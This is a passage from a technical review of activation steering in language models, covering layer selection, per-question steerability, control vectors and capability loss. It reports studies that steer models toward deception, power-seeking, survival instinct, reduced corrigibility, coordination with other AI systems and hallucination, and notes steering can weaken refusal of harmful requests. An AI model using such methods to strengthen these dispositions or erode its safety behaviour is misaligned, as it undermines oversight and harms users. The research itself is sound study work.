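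Finding the two sets took 992,000 runs, because it meant trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on 200 questions. When limited to 6,400 runs, the number the layer-ranking network needed, the two-set method still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama.

The same explanation could account for part of the gain in *Where to Steer*. Eight of its 13 datasets offer only Yes and No as answers, so its network could have learned which answer shows the behaviour, along with anything it learned about layers.

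Nelwan and Wicaksono also took the best layers for one question and used them on another question with the same correct answer. In all 12 combinations they tested, each question's own layers worked better. So the best layers differ even between questions with the same answer, but the network doesn't use these differences consistently in its predictions.

Choosing the number of layers helped less than choosing which ones. The method used 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept nearly all the gain from always using three. In Llama, with the full vector added at each layer, the method also reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. Almost all of the reduction came from one trait, the desire to create allies.

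### When the wording changes

A choice of layer is of little use if it changes whenever someone rewords the texts used to build the vectors. When Le and Le reworded these texts, the layer chosen by LayerNavigator moved by up to 17 positions. The largest shifts occurred with vectors built by methods other than mean difference. For mean-difference vectors, the average shift ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 positions across nine combinations of model and trait.

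This is only indirect evidence about choosing a layer for each input, since LayerNavigator picks one layer per behaviour. A network that predicts the layer from a prompt's meaning might well pick the same layer for two wordings of one question. But the best layer could differ between the wordings, and then that prediction would be wrong for one of them.

A tester can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by steering at many layers and varying the strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to estimate how closely a token's activation $h$ resembles examples of the unwanted behaviour. When the intervention is a steering vector, their formula reduces to

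$$h' = h + g(h)\,c\,v$$

where $g(h)$ is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1. With a coefficient of 2, a token rated 0.9 receives an effective coefficient of 1.8, and a token rated 0.1 receives 0.2. Combined with existing steering methods, this gave a better trade-off between reducing toxic text and preserving the model's other abilities. It needs a set of neutral texts for the classifiers to leave alone, and a high rating shows that a token resembles the unwanted behaviour, which doesn't guarantee that steering at that layer will change it.

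Hundia and colleagues use the activations to predict whether steering worked, rather than to adjust its strength. On datasets where the two groups of activations were well separated, they could predict this for each example from the position of a generated token's activation along the mean-difference line. The predictions were most accurate at the layers with the best separation and required no labels for the new examples. A tester could use them to flag individual answers for checking.

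### Reading a weak average

A vector can have a weak average effect at one layer even though many questions respond at another. Gadgil and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. At the best fixed layer for each behaviour, average steerability was only 0.229, and steering pushed 52 per cent of questions the right way. When the layer was predicted for each question, steerability rose to 0.985 and the share to 78 per cent. A tester who saw only the fixed-layer result could have dropped a vector that worked on most questions.

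The sweep already produces a score for every question at every layer, so a tester should keep these scores as well as the averages. Counting the questions that steering affects at one or more layers would exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that the hindsight ceiling does. A fairer check is to word each question in two ways, choose its layer with one wording and measure the effect with the other.

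Success with a different layer for each question is weaker evidence about what training would do, though. Training produces a single set of weights that handles every prompt, with no separate network to choose where to intervene. A trained model can still respond differently to different prompts, but it learns those differences from its training data. The layer networks learn from whichever layer moved each answer most, so they show the behaviour under unusually favourable conditions. Using one layer and coefficient throughout imitates a uniform change more closely, and a tester who wants to forecast the effect of training should report that result first.

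Some answers stay the same wherever the vector is injected. Nelwan and Wicaksono identified 206 test cases in which the unsteered model strongly favoured the answer opposed to the trait. In 155 of them, none of their ways of choosing layers changed the answer, even an exhaustive search over every set of three layers. They tried only two preset ways of setting the coefficient, so stronger coefficients might have changed some of these answers, as might a different vector.

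## Which behaviours and inputs respond to steering

Steering fails on some questions at every layer, and it barely changes some behaviours. Tan and colleagues revealed this by computing steerability separately for each question, where earlier studies had reported averages. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 model-written questions about a model's personality, opinions or goals.

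### Inputs that move the wrong way

Every dataset contained questions on which the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way, and in several datasets these were almost half of the questions. The slopes gathered around one positive value for questions about accepting a neutral change of goals, but formed two clusters for questions about taking a small reward now over a larger one later.

These counts include small shifts. If steering lowers a question's score from 5 to 4.9, the question counts as moving the wrong way, even though the model gives the same answer. The share of wrong-way questions therefore measures how inconsistent a vector's effect is, but not how many answers it changes for the worse.

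The answer format explains part of the inconsistency. The answer that shows the behaviour can be A or B, and in many datasets also Yes or No. Tan and colleagues balanced these options before building their vectors, yet the vectors worked better when a particular option showed the behaviour. Questions were usually easier to steer when that option was Yes, while whether A or B worked better varied between datasets.

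A steering vector that also favours Yes over No can push half of the questions the wrong way. As an invented example, suppose each unit of coefficient raises the score by 0.5 because of the behaviour, and also favours Yes over No by 1.5. The slope is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 where Yes shows the behaviour, and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 where No does. With equal numbers of both, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success. Reporting the two groups separately would expose the problem.

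The bias lies in how far steering moves each answer, so correcting the model's existing preference for one answer wouldn't help. The format accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests how the answer format affects steering by changing the labels and comparing mean-difference vectors with random vectors of the same length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original labels and about zero with reversed ones. Reversing the labels should have left the effect unchanged if the vector encoded only the behaviour, or reversed its sign if the vector encoded only the label, so an effect near zero suggests that the two influences roughly cancelled. The effect was also large with direct answers (5.49) and opaque labels (4.71), so the original labels can't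 account for all of it.

### Why some behaviours respond better

Tan and colleagues tested two models and found that the same behaviours tended to respond well to steering in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models' steerability scores. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behaviour had only one dataset, so a low score could mean that the behaviour is hard to steer or that the dataset's questions are poor.

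They also repeated the layer sweep on the worst datasets to check whether they had steered at the wrong layer. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of these datasets, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the low averages, although individual questions might still have responded better at other layers.

Vectors that worked in the original setting usually kept working when a system message or an added sentence encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and altered settings was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for a quick test, because developers often want behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

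### Seven ways to build a vector

Better contrast pairs might make steering more reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 of the datasets, using Llama 2 7B at layer 13. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

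All seven types moved the average score in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, the score moved the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of questions. This share varied more between behaviours, from 9.5 to 22.5 per cent in the six most steerable datasets to around half in the six least steerable.

Vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun's longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports much weaker agreement on individual questions, with negative correlations for some pairs of prompt types. If one vector shifts the model's answer to a question the wrong way, a vector built from a different type of prompt may shift it the right way, so it's worth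 trying one before giving up on that question.

Steering had larger effects, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, for behaviours whose pair differences agreed more with one another. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement with the average cosine similarity that LayerNavigator uses as $C$. Behaviours also responded better when their two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, relative to their spread.

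Disagreement makes the mean-difference vector shorter, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its angle to the vector $v$, then

$$\|v\| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\Delta_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

When all the differences have the same length $L$, the average cosine is $\|v\|/L$. The thesis found that the differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within each dataset were equal in length, the average cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

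However, higher agreement doesn't always mean a better vector. Adding instructions to the prompts raised the agreement considerably without improving the steering. This is probably because every pair then contains nearly the same instruction, whose effect on the activations appears in every difference. A tester can use agreement to compare behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but not to decide which form of prompt is best.

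### Fifty behaviours at one layer

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what developers want to change, such as tone or the character a model plays. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in written answers. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or neutral behaviour, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They took the mean-difference vector from layer 15 of 32 and added it at the same layer. GPT-4.1 then graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

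The table compares the average trait scores with those from telling the same model in the prompt to take on the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

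The fifth type, formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at capital letters. Steering made its largest gains over prompting on misaligned behaviours, including a rise of more than 60 points for hallucination. A model trained to be accurate may resist a prompt that asks it to make things up, which would give steering an advantage there.

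Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. A poor choice of layer could also explain the results. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for every behaviour, based on earlier studies, and acknowledge that a sweep of layers might improve the behaviours that now seem unsteerable. A vector for Marie Curie might work better at another layer, or at several. The prompting score shows that the model can imitate the public figures, so the failure comes from this way of steering, not from a lack of knowledge in the model.

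The experiment with different coefficients gave a different ranking. Character types and formatting reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misalignment had lower peak scores. Public figures did worst in both experiments, so that result is the most reliable. The ranking of the other types seems to depend on the settings.

Despite the high score for personality traits, steered answers were on average less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers averaged about 88 for coherence and 78.6 or 82.4 for relevance, depending on the model. The judge graded traits, coherence and relevance separately, so an answer could score highly for extraversion while ignoring the question. As the coefficient increased, trait scores rose and then fell, whereas coherence and relevance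 fell throughout. Averages over all trials may therefore understate the quality of answers at a well-chosen coefficient.

A stricter measure counts a steered answer as a success only if it both shows the behaviour and responds sensibly to the prompt. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, applied this measure to 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models, grading 1.4 million steered answers. They excluded cases where the unsteered model already showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of successes with mean-difference vectors.

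| Model | Formatting | Conversational habits | Personas, topics and overall style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

The rates are low partly because they average over 45 coefficients, many of which were too weak or too strong. A tester who chose a coefficient for each concept would do better. The differences between the columns are more informative. In all three models, steering changed formatting less than half as often as it changed conversational habits, such as asking a clarifying question. It produced personas nearly as often as conversational habits, so these results don't show that steering generally fails on characters.

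The range of coefficients that worked also varied greatly between concepts, but less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in the coefficient took the model from showing too little of the concept to writing incoherent text. Using one coefficient for every behaviour would make these concepts look unsteerable, just as using one layer might.

### Whether activations predict success

Researchers disagree about whether a tester can predict which behaviours will respond. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the separation of the two groups and the average trait score after steering ($r = -0.045$). They advise against choosing coefficients from simple statistics of the vector. However, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found strong correlations in six models on 38 datasets of persona, truthfulness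 and safety questions.

Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the vector's length with how widely the activations in each group are scattered:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and each trace (Tr) is the group's total variance, summed over all the numbers in an activation. Suppose two behaviours both have vectors of length 4, but each group's total variance is 4 for the first behaviour and 40 for the second. The ratios are then 16/8 = 2 and 16/80 = 0.2. The raw distance is the same for both behaviours, but the ratio is higher for the one with less scatter.

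| | Bas and Novak | Braun and colleagues | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Raw separation | Agreement among pairs; separation relative to spread | Agreement among pairs; signal-to-noise ratio |
| Measure of success | Trait score in written answers | Change in answer logits; share of wrong-way questions | Slope of answer logits |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Six, from three families |
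| Layers | 15 | 13 | Many, each paired with every dataset |
| Result | No correlation | Higher values went with better steering | Correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because raw separation predicted steerability poorly in both studies. On the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated steerability with raw separation alone, measured as the squared length of the vector. The correlation was −0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, but dividing the squared length by the scatter raised it to 0.70.

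However, the rank correlation for length alone was 0.49 in the same model, which suggests that a few extreme values hid a moderate relationship. Bas and Novak's rank correlation was −0.12. In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72, so Bas and Novak's negative result might not hold for those families.

There is also some doubt about what Bas and Novak correlated, because they describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the texts used to build the vector. They measured success by the trait score itself, not by its increase over the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already shows could score well with a useless vector. With 50 behaviours, the 95 per cent interval for their correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a strong linear relationship between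 the two things they measured, but not a strong relationship between the signal-to-noise ratio and the effect of steering.

The positive results also have a weakness, because Bhattarai and Alhanai left the vectors at their natural lengths, and both steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio rise with length. Part of the correlation between the two may therefore reflect stronger steering instead of a better direction. The correlation remained at 0.74 when they controlled separately for layer and for dataset, but vectors can still differ in length within a layer or a dataset. Repeating the analysis with vectors of equal length would show whether length contributes to the correlation.

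The evidence from Braun and colleagues is less affected by this problem, because they also predicted the share of questions that move the wrong way. As long as the response is roughly linear, that share doesn't depend on the vector's length, so agreement among pairs seems to give information about the vector's direction as well as its length.

An experiment with artificial activations offers a possible explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai hid a known behaviour direction among many unrelated ones and checked how closely the mean-difference vector matched it. The closeness of the match had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so a high ratio may indicate that the pairs have isolated the behaviour well. The experiment had no later layers to respond to the vector, so it can't show whether a well-isolated direction will change the output.

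The better predictors are therefore useful for ranking behaviours on multiple-choice questions. There is little evidence on whether they are also useful for written answers, because Bas and Novak tested only raw separation.

### What to check before steering

A tester can first check whether the vector is stable by building it twice, from separate halves of the pairs, and comparing the two directions. In Braun's thesis, a vector from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500, and vectors for steerable behaviours settled with fewer pairs. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity somewhat, so separate halves are a stricter test. If the two directions differ substantially, the tester needs more or cleaner pairs before drawing any conclusion about the behaviour. More data may also allow stronger steering. In Bas and Novak's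 vegan persona example, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before the text deteriorated.

Next, the tester can compute the agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio and compare them with those of a behaviour known to respond to steering in the same model. The comparison should use the same question format and layer. None of these studies establishes a cut-off that applies to every model, so the tester can still continue after a low value, but should treat it as a warning that steering may not work.

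The pairs also need checking for answer labels that differ systematically between the two sides. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task where the model had to say whether one sentence contradicted or followed from another. On contradiction items, almost all the successes had the answer "contradiction" and the failures had "entailment", so a vector built from successes and failures mostly captured the difference between the two words. The paper proposes balancing successes and failures within each class, removing the part of the vector that directly favours an answer word, or swapping the labels in some examples. Counting the labels on each side of the pairs takes seconds and would catch the simplest cases.

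Some steering uses directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into thousands of separate features. For these directions, a tester can roughly predict how much steering is needed without running the language model. *Look Before You Steer* compared each feature's direction with its 50 nearest neighbours and measured the steering coefficient needed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with closer neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients, perhaps because pushing one feature also activates others related to refusal. At layer 20, the rank correlation between closeness and coefficient was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. It was also weak in Llama 3.1 8B, and disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B.

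After that, the option that needs the least compute is to steer for only a few tokens. Fan and colleagues compared steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens of an answer and trained a classifier to predict whether the full answer would express the concept too weakly, succeed or become incoherent. On concepts absent from training, it scored about 0.72 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the three outcomes equally and reaches 1 when every prediction is right. This could shorten the search for a coefficient, but only for someone who already has a trained classifier for the model.

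### A resistant behaviour or a bad vector

When steering fails, prompting can help explain why. If an instruction produces the behaviour, the model is capable of it, and the failure comes from the vector, the layer, the coefficient or the limits of adding a fixed vector. If prompting fails too, the model may be incapable of the behaviour, or its training may suppress it. A failed prompt isn't conclusive, though, because steering can succeed where prompting does poorly, as it did for hallucination in Bas and Novak's study.

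The tester should also try negative coefficients. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the mean-difference vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of four tasks. A tester who tried only positive coefficients at one layer could wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not respond to steering. If the effect is strong but reversed, the direction does influence the behaviour, and the tester should look for a layer where positive coefficients increase it.

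A small effect in the right direction needs a control, because adding almost any vector can change the output. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several vectors chosen to improve the detection of pneumonia on chest X-rays did improve it, but they did no better than 20 random vectors of the same length added at the same layer.

Random vectors are a lenient control because they usually lie far from the directions along which activations normally vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One draws random directions from the eight main directions of variation in the activations. The other randomly flips the signs of the real pair differences before averaging them, which removes the consistent link to the behaviour but leaves the rest of the construction unchanged.

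With few pairs, a flipped vector can still resemble the original. In the earlier example, the differences were (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), and the vector was (2, 0). Flipping only the second difference gives an average of about (1.33, 0.67), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original. If this vector also steers well, that is only weak evidence against the original. A tester should draw many flipped vectors, check how closely they align with the original, and rescale them to its length so that the doses match.

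Even a vector that outperforms all these controls may not be specific to the behaviour. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) recommends a comparison with the vector for a competing request, because a random vector doesn't contain what the two requests have in common. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the part they share is their average, which accounts for $(1 + c)/2$ of each one's squared length. At a similarity of 0.8, the shared part accounts for 90 per cent, and only the remaining 10 per cent differs between the two requests. If a vector for utilitarian answers and one for a rival theory change the answers in the same way, the tester has probably built a vector for moral language in general.

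Raising the steering strength until the output changes is a poor way to test whether a prompt responds to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts did not respond at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved the answer logits on almost all of these prompts, but the written answers were often incoherent or off-topic.

If the vector is stable, the labels are balanced and a second type of prompt also fails, the tester can sweep the layers again for that behaviour. The last option is to train a vector directly to produce the behaviour, as Sinii and colleagues did for maths. If the trained vector works, the contrast pairs were the problem. If it also fails across a range of layers and coefficients, the behaviour probably needs more than a fixed shift, and fine-tuning might still produce it.

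## Capability loss and free-text behaviour under steering

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also make the model worse at other things, and a change in the model's multiple-choice answers may not carry over to its free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for both problems in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (inventing facts or accepting false premises), corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj fixed every layer and coefficient before the final tests, so the final scores aren't inflated by choosing the settings that scored best on them.

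### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

Raj scored each two-choice question by the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two options. Let $B(c, \ell)$ be the average of this probability over the validation questions, with coefficient $c$ at layer $\ell$. A first pass tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer and found the layer with the largest difference between them. A second pass tried coefficients from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, at the nine layers centred on that one. The chosen layer was

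$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\Big[\max_{c>0}\big(B(c,\ell) - B(0,\ell)\big) + \max_{c<0}\big(B(0,\ell) - B(c,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the largest increase in the behaviour at that layer, and the second is the largest decrease. Suppose the best coefficients at layer 12 raise a behaviour by 10 points and lower it by 12, while those at layer 14 raise it by 18 and lower it by 2. The rule selects layer 12 because its total is 22, against 20 for layer 14. A developer who only wants more of the behaviour would do better to use only the first term, which selects layer 14.

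The table gives the chosen layers, numbered from 0. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
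| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The best layers for Llama 2 match the peak that Panickssery and colleagues found. Within each model, the best layer varied by at most four layers, but a tester who copied layer 13 from the other models to Qwen2.5 would have steered four to six layers too early.

Raj then chose the coefficient under a cap on lost accuracy, measured on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a text). A coefficient passed if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy was a loss smaller than the cap on all three. For example, if accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.5 points and the lower bound was a fall of 1.8 points, the coefficient would fail a 1-point cap on that benchmark and pass a 3-point one. Raj took the passing coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero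 if none helped.

### What held on new data

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases for each cap. Across all three caps, Raj ended up with 109 different non-zero settings. Their effects on the behaviour were similar on new questions. The average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945.

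The capabilities held up less well:

| Cap on lost accuracy | Cases with a non-zero coefficient | Cases that kept both the gain and the capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point cap, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at this cap, but none of Llama 2's three did. At the 3-point cap, Mistral had the fewest passes (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the most (12 of 14).

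Some of the failures at 1 point are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering turns 3 per cent of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions from right to wrong and another 3 per cent from wrong to right. The model has lost nothing on average, but the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{1172}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points, which puts the lower bound more than a point below zero. The setting fails although it did no net harm. Choosing the strongest coefficient that passes makes this worse, because such a coefficient has often only just passed, with some luck, and the luck doesn't repeat.

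Raj chose the layer only for its effect on the behaviour and checked the benchmarks afterwards, so another layer might have given nearly the same gain with less capability loss. The difference between layers could be large. In Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues got the best results for compassion at layer 29, but with high coefficients the text became much less coherent beyond layer 30.

### Whether the direction matters

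Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three sets of 20 control vectors. Vectors in the first set had random directions and the same length as the real vector. The second set contained shuffled vectors, the sign-flipping control described earlier. Vectors in the third set also had random directions, but Raj scaled each one until it disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while the average gain for the controls was close to zero.

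The averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A shuffled vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so if opposite vectors have opposite effects, the average is close to zero even when single vectors steer strongly. A more informative measure is how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls, which with 20 draws means beating nearly all of them. It did so in 105 of 109 settings against random vectors of the same length, in 92 against the vectors matched for disturbance, and in 79 against the shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1, it beat the shuffled vectors by this measure in only 17 of 32 settings.

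*SteerCheck* shows why shuffled vectors are harder to beat. Its researchers tested a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each type. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they matched the controls on their side effects instead:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

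Here $x$ runs over neutral prompts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities. They scaled every vector until $\kappa$ was about 0.1, without using the behaviour score to set the scale. For a single token, a $\kappa$ of 0.1 is roughly the change from a 50–50 choice between two words to a 71–29 choice.

The real vector moved the behaviour score by 4.23 logits. The table compares this with the controls.

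| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixes of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it, so they were close to being the same vector. Having many pairs doesn't prevent this. The typical size of the similarity is approximately

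$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(\Delta_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|\Delta_i\|)}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out. For the differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0) from the earlier worked example, $A = \sqrt{14/16} \approx 0.94$. For the 128 pairs in Qwen3-14B it was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58. A tester can compute $A$ from the stored activations in a moment.

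The random directions moved the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. Disturbing this model in almost any direction apparently made it somewhat less sycophantic on these questions. A similar drift could go unnoticed in Raj's averages, which combine settings meant to raise a behaviour with settings meant to lower it. The drift would count as a gain in one group and a loss in the other.

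Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73 per cent of its effect. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that the direction matters, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well. This comparison is enough for a developer who wants to see the changed behaviour, but it does not establish that the vector is the model's own representation of sycophancy.

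### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj also ran the settings from the 3-point cap on two tests not used to choose them. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by 6.6 per cent on average. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average.

The GSM8K result is less certain for any one setting. Only 14 of the 56 cases had a confidence interval entirely below zero, and the other 42 intervals included zero. The intervals are wide because Raj used just 64 problems. If steering turns 12 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 10.9 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 1. Fourteen clear losses are still many more than the one or two that chance would produce, and both kinds of damage tended to grow with the relative dose (rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K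 and 0.82 for WikiText-2). Steering probably did reduce maths ability, although the trial can't show by how much in each case.

The damage may not have shown up in the protected tests because the model only had to choose among given answers. A maths problem requires several steps of written working, and the vector affects every token of it. If a solution takes ten steps and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99 to 98 per cent, the chance of a correct solution falls from 90 to 82 per cent. The same one-point drop would barely change accuracy on a single multiple-choice question.

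Other studies find the same trade-off with different methods. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed the target behaviour but lowered accuracy and coherence. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. They also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, mean-difference vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and on average across the other four languages. But fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance fell by 0.27 and 0.61. Checking quality only on prompts like those used for tuning would have missed more than half of these losses in the other languages. Yang and colleagues steered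 at layer 20 of 26, so an earlier layer might have done less harm.

Steering one behaviour can change others. Raj steered each behaviour at a relative dose of 0.2 and measured the other six. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted the direction of the side effect (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04). The side effects were largest about 42 per cent of the way through the models, averaging 0.036, against 0.016 or less at the other depths tested. In three of the four models, most of the chosen layers were also at about that depth. Steering for one trait can also weaken unrelated safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

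One way to reduce the damage is to leave alone the tokens that already show the trait. A fixed vector lowered Llama-3.3-70B's scores on all three benchmarks that Herbster and colleagues used, even at the settings they had selected. They did better with a method that uses the decision boundary of a probe. If $\rho$ is an activation's position along the probe's direction $\hat v$, and $m$ is the boundary, they replace $h$ with

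$$h' = h + 2c\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{when } \rho < m$$

and otherwise leave it unchanged. With $c = 1$ and $m = 1$, a token at −2 moves to 4, a token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1, and a token at 3 stays where it is. This method restored honesty and compassion about as well as a fixed vector and preserved the benchmark scores best.

### From two options to written answers

For the last part of the trial, Raj had the models answer 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings from the 3-point cap. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which model had written them or how Raj had steered it. The last two columns below, calculated from Raj's averages, show half the difference between the scores under positive and negative steering, and how far the average of those two scores lies from the unsteered score.

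| Behaviour | Negative steering | Unsteered | Positive steering | Effect of the direction | Shift under both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Negative steering lowered refusal, but positive steering also lowered it slightly. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered.

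The shift common to both steering directions is about the same size for all three behaviours. A plausible explanation is that any strong steering makes a model slightly worse at answering, and worse answers are more likely to contain invented facts. The effect of direction outweighed this shared shift for sycophancy, but hallucination showed only the shared shift. Separating the two effects this way is approximate, because the positive and negative coefficients were not always the same size and each score comes from fewer than a hundred answers.

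The change of format seems to matter more here than the change of questions. Raj also tried the hallucination vectors on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that was not used to build or tune them. The vectors moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, so they worked on unfamiliar questions when the model only had to choose between two answers.

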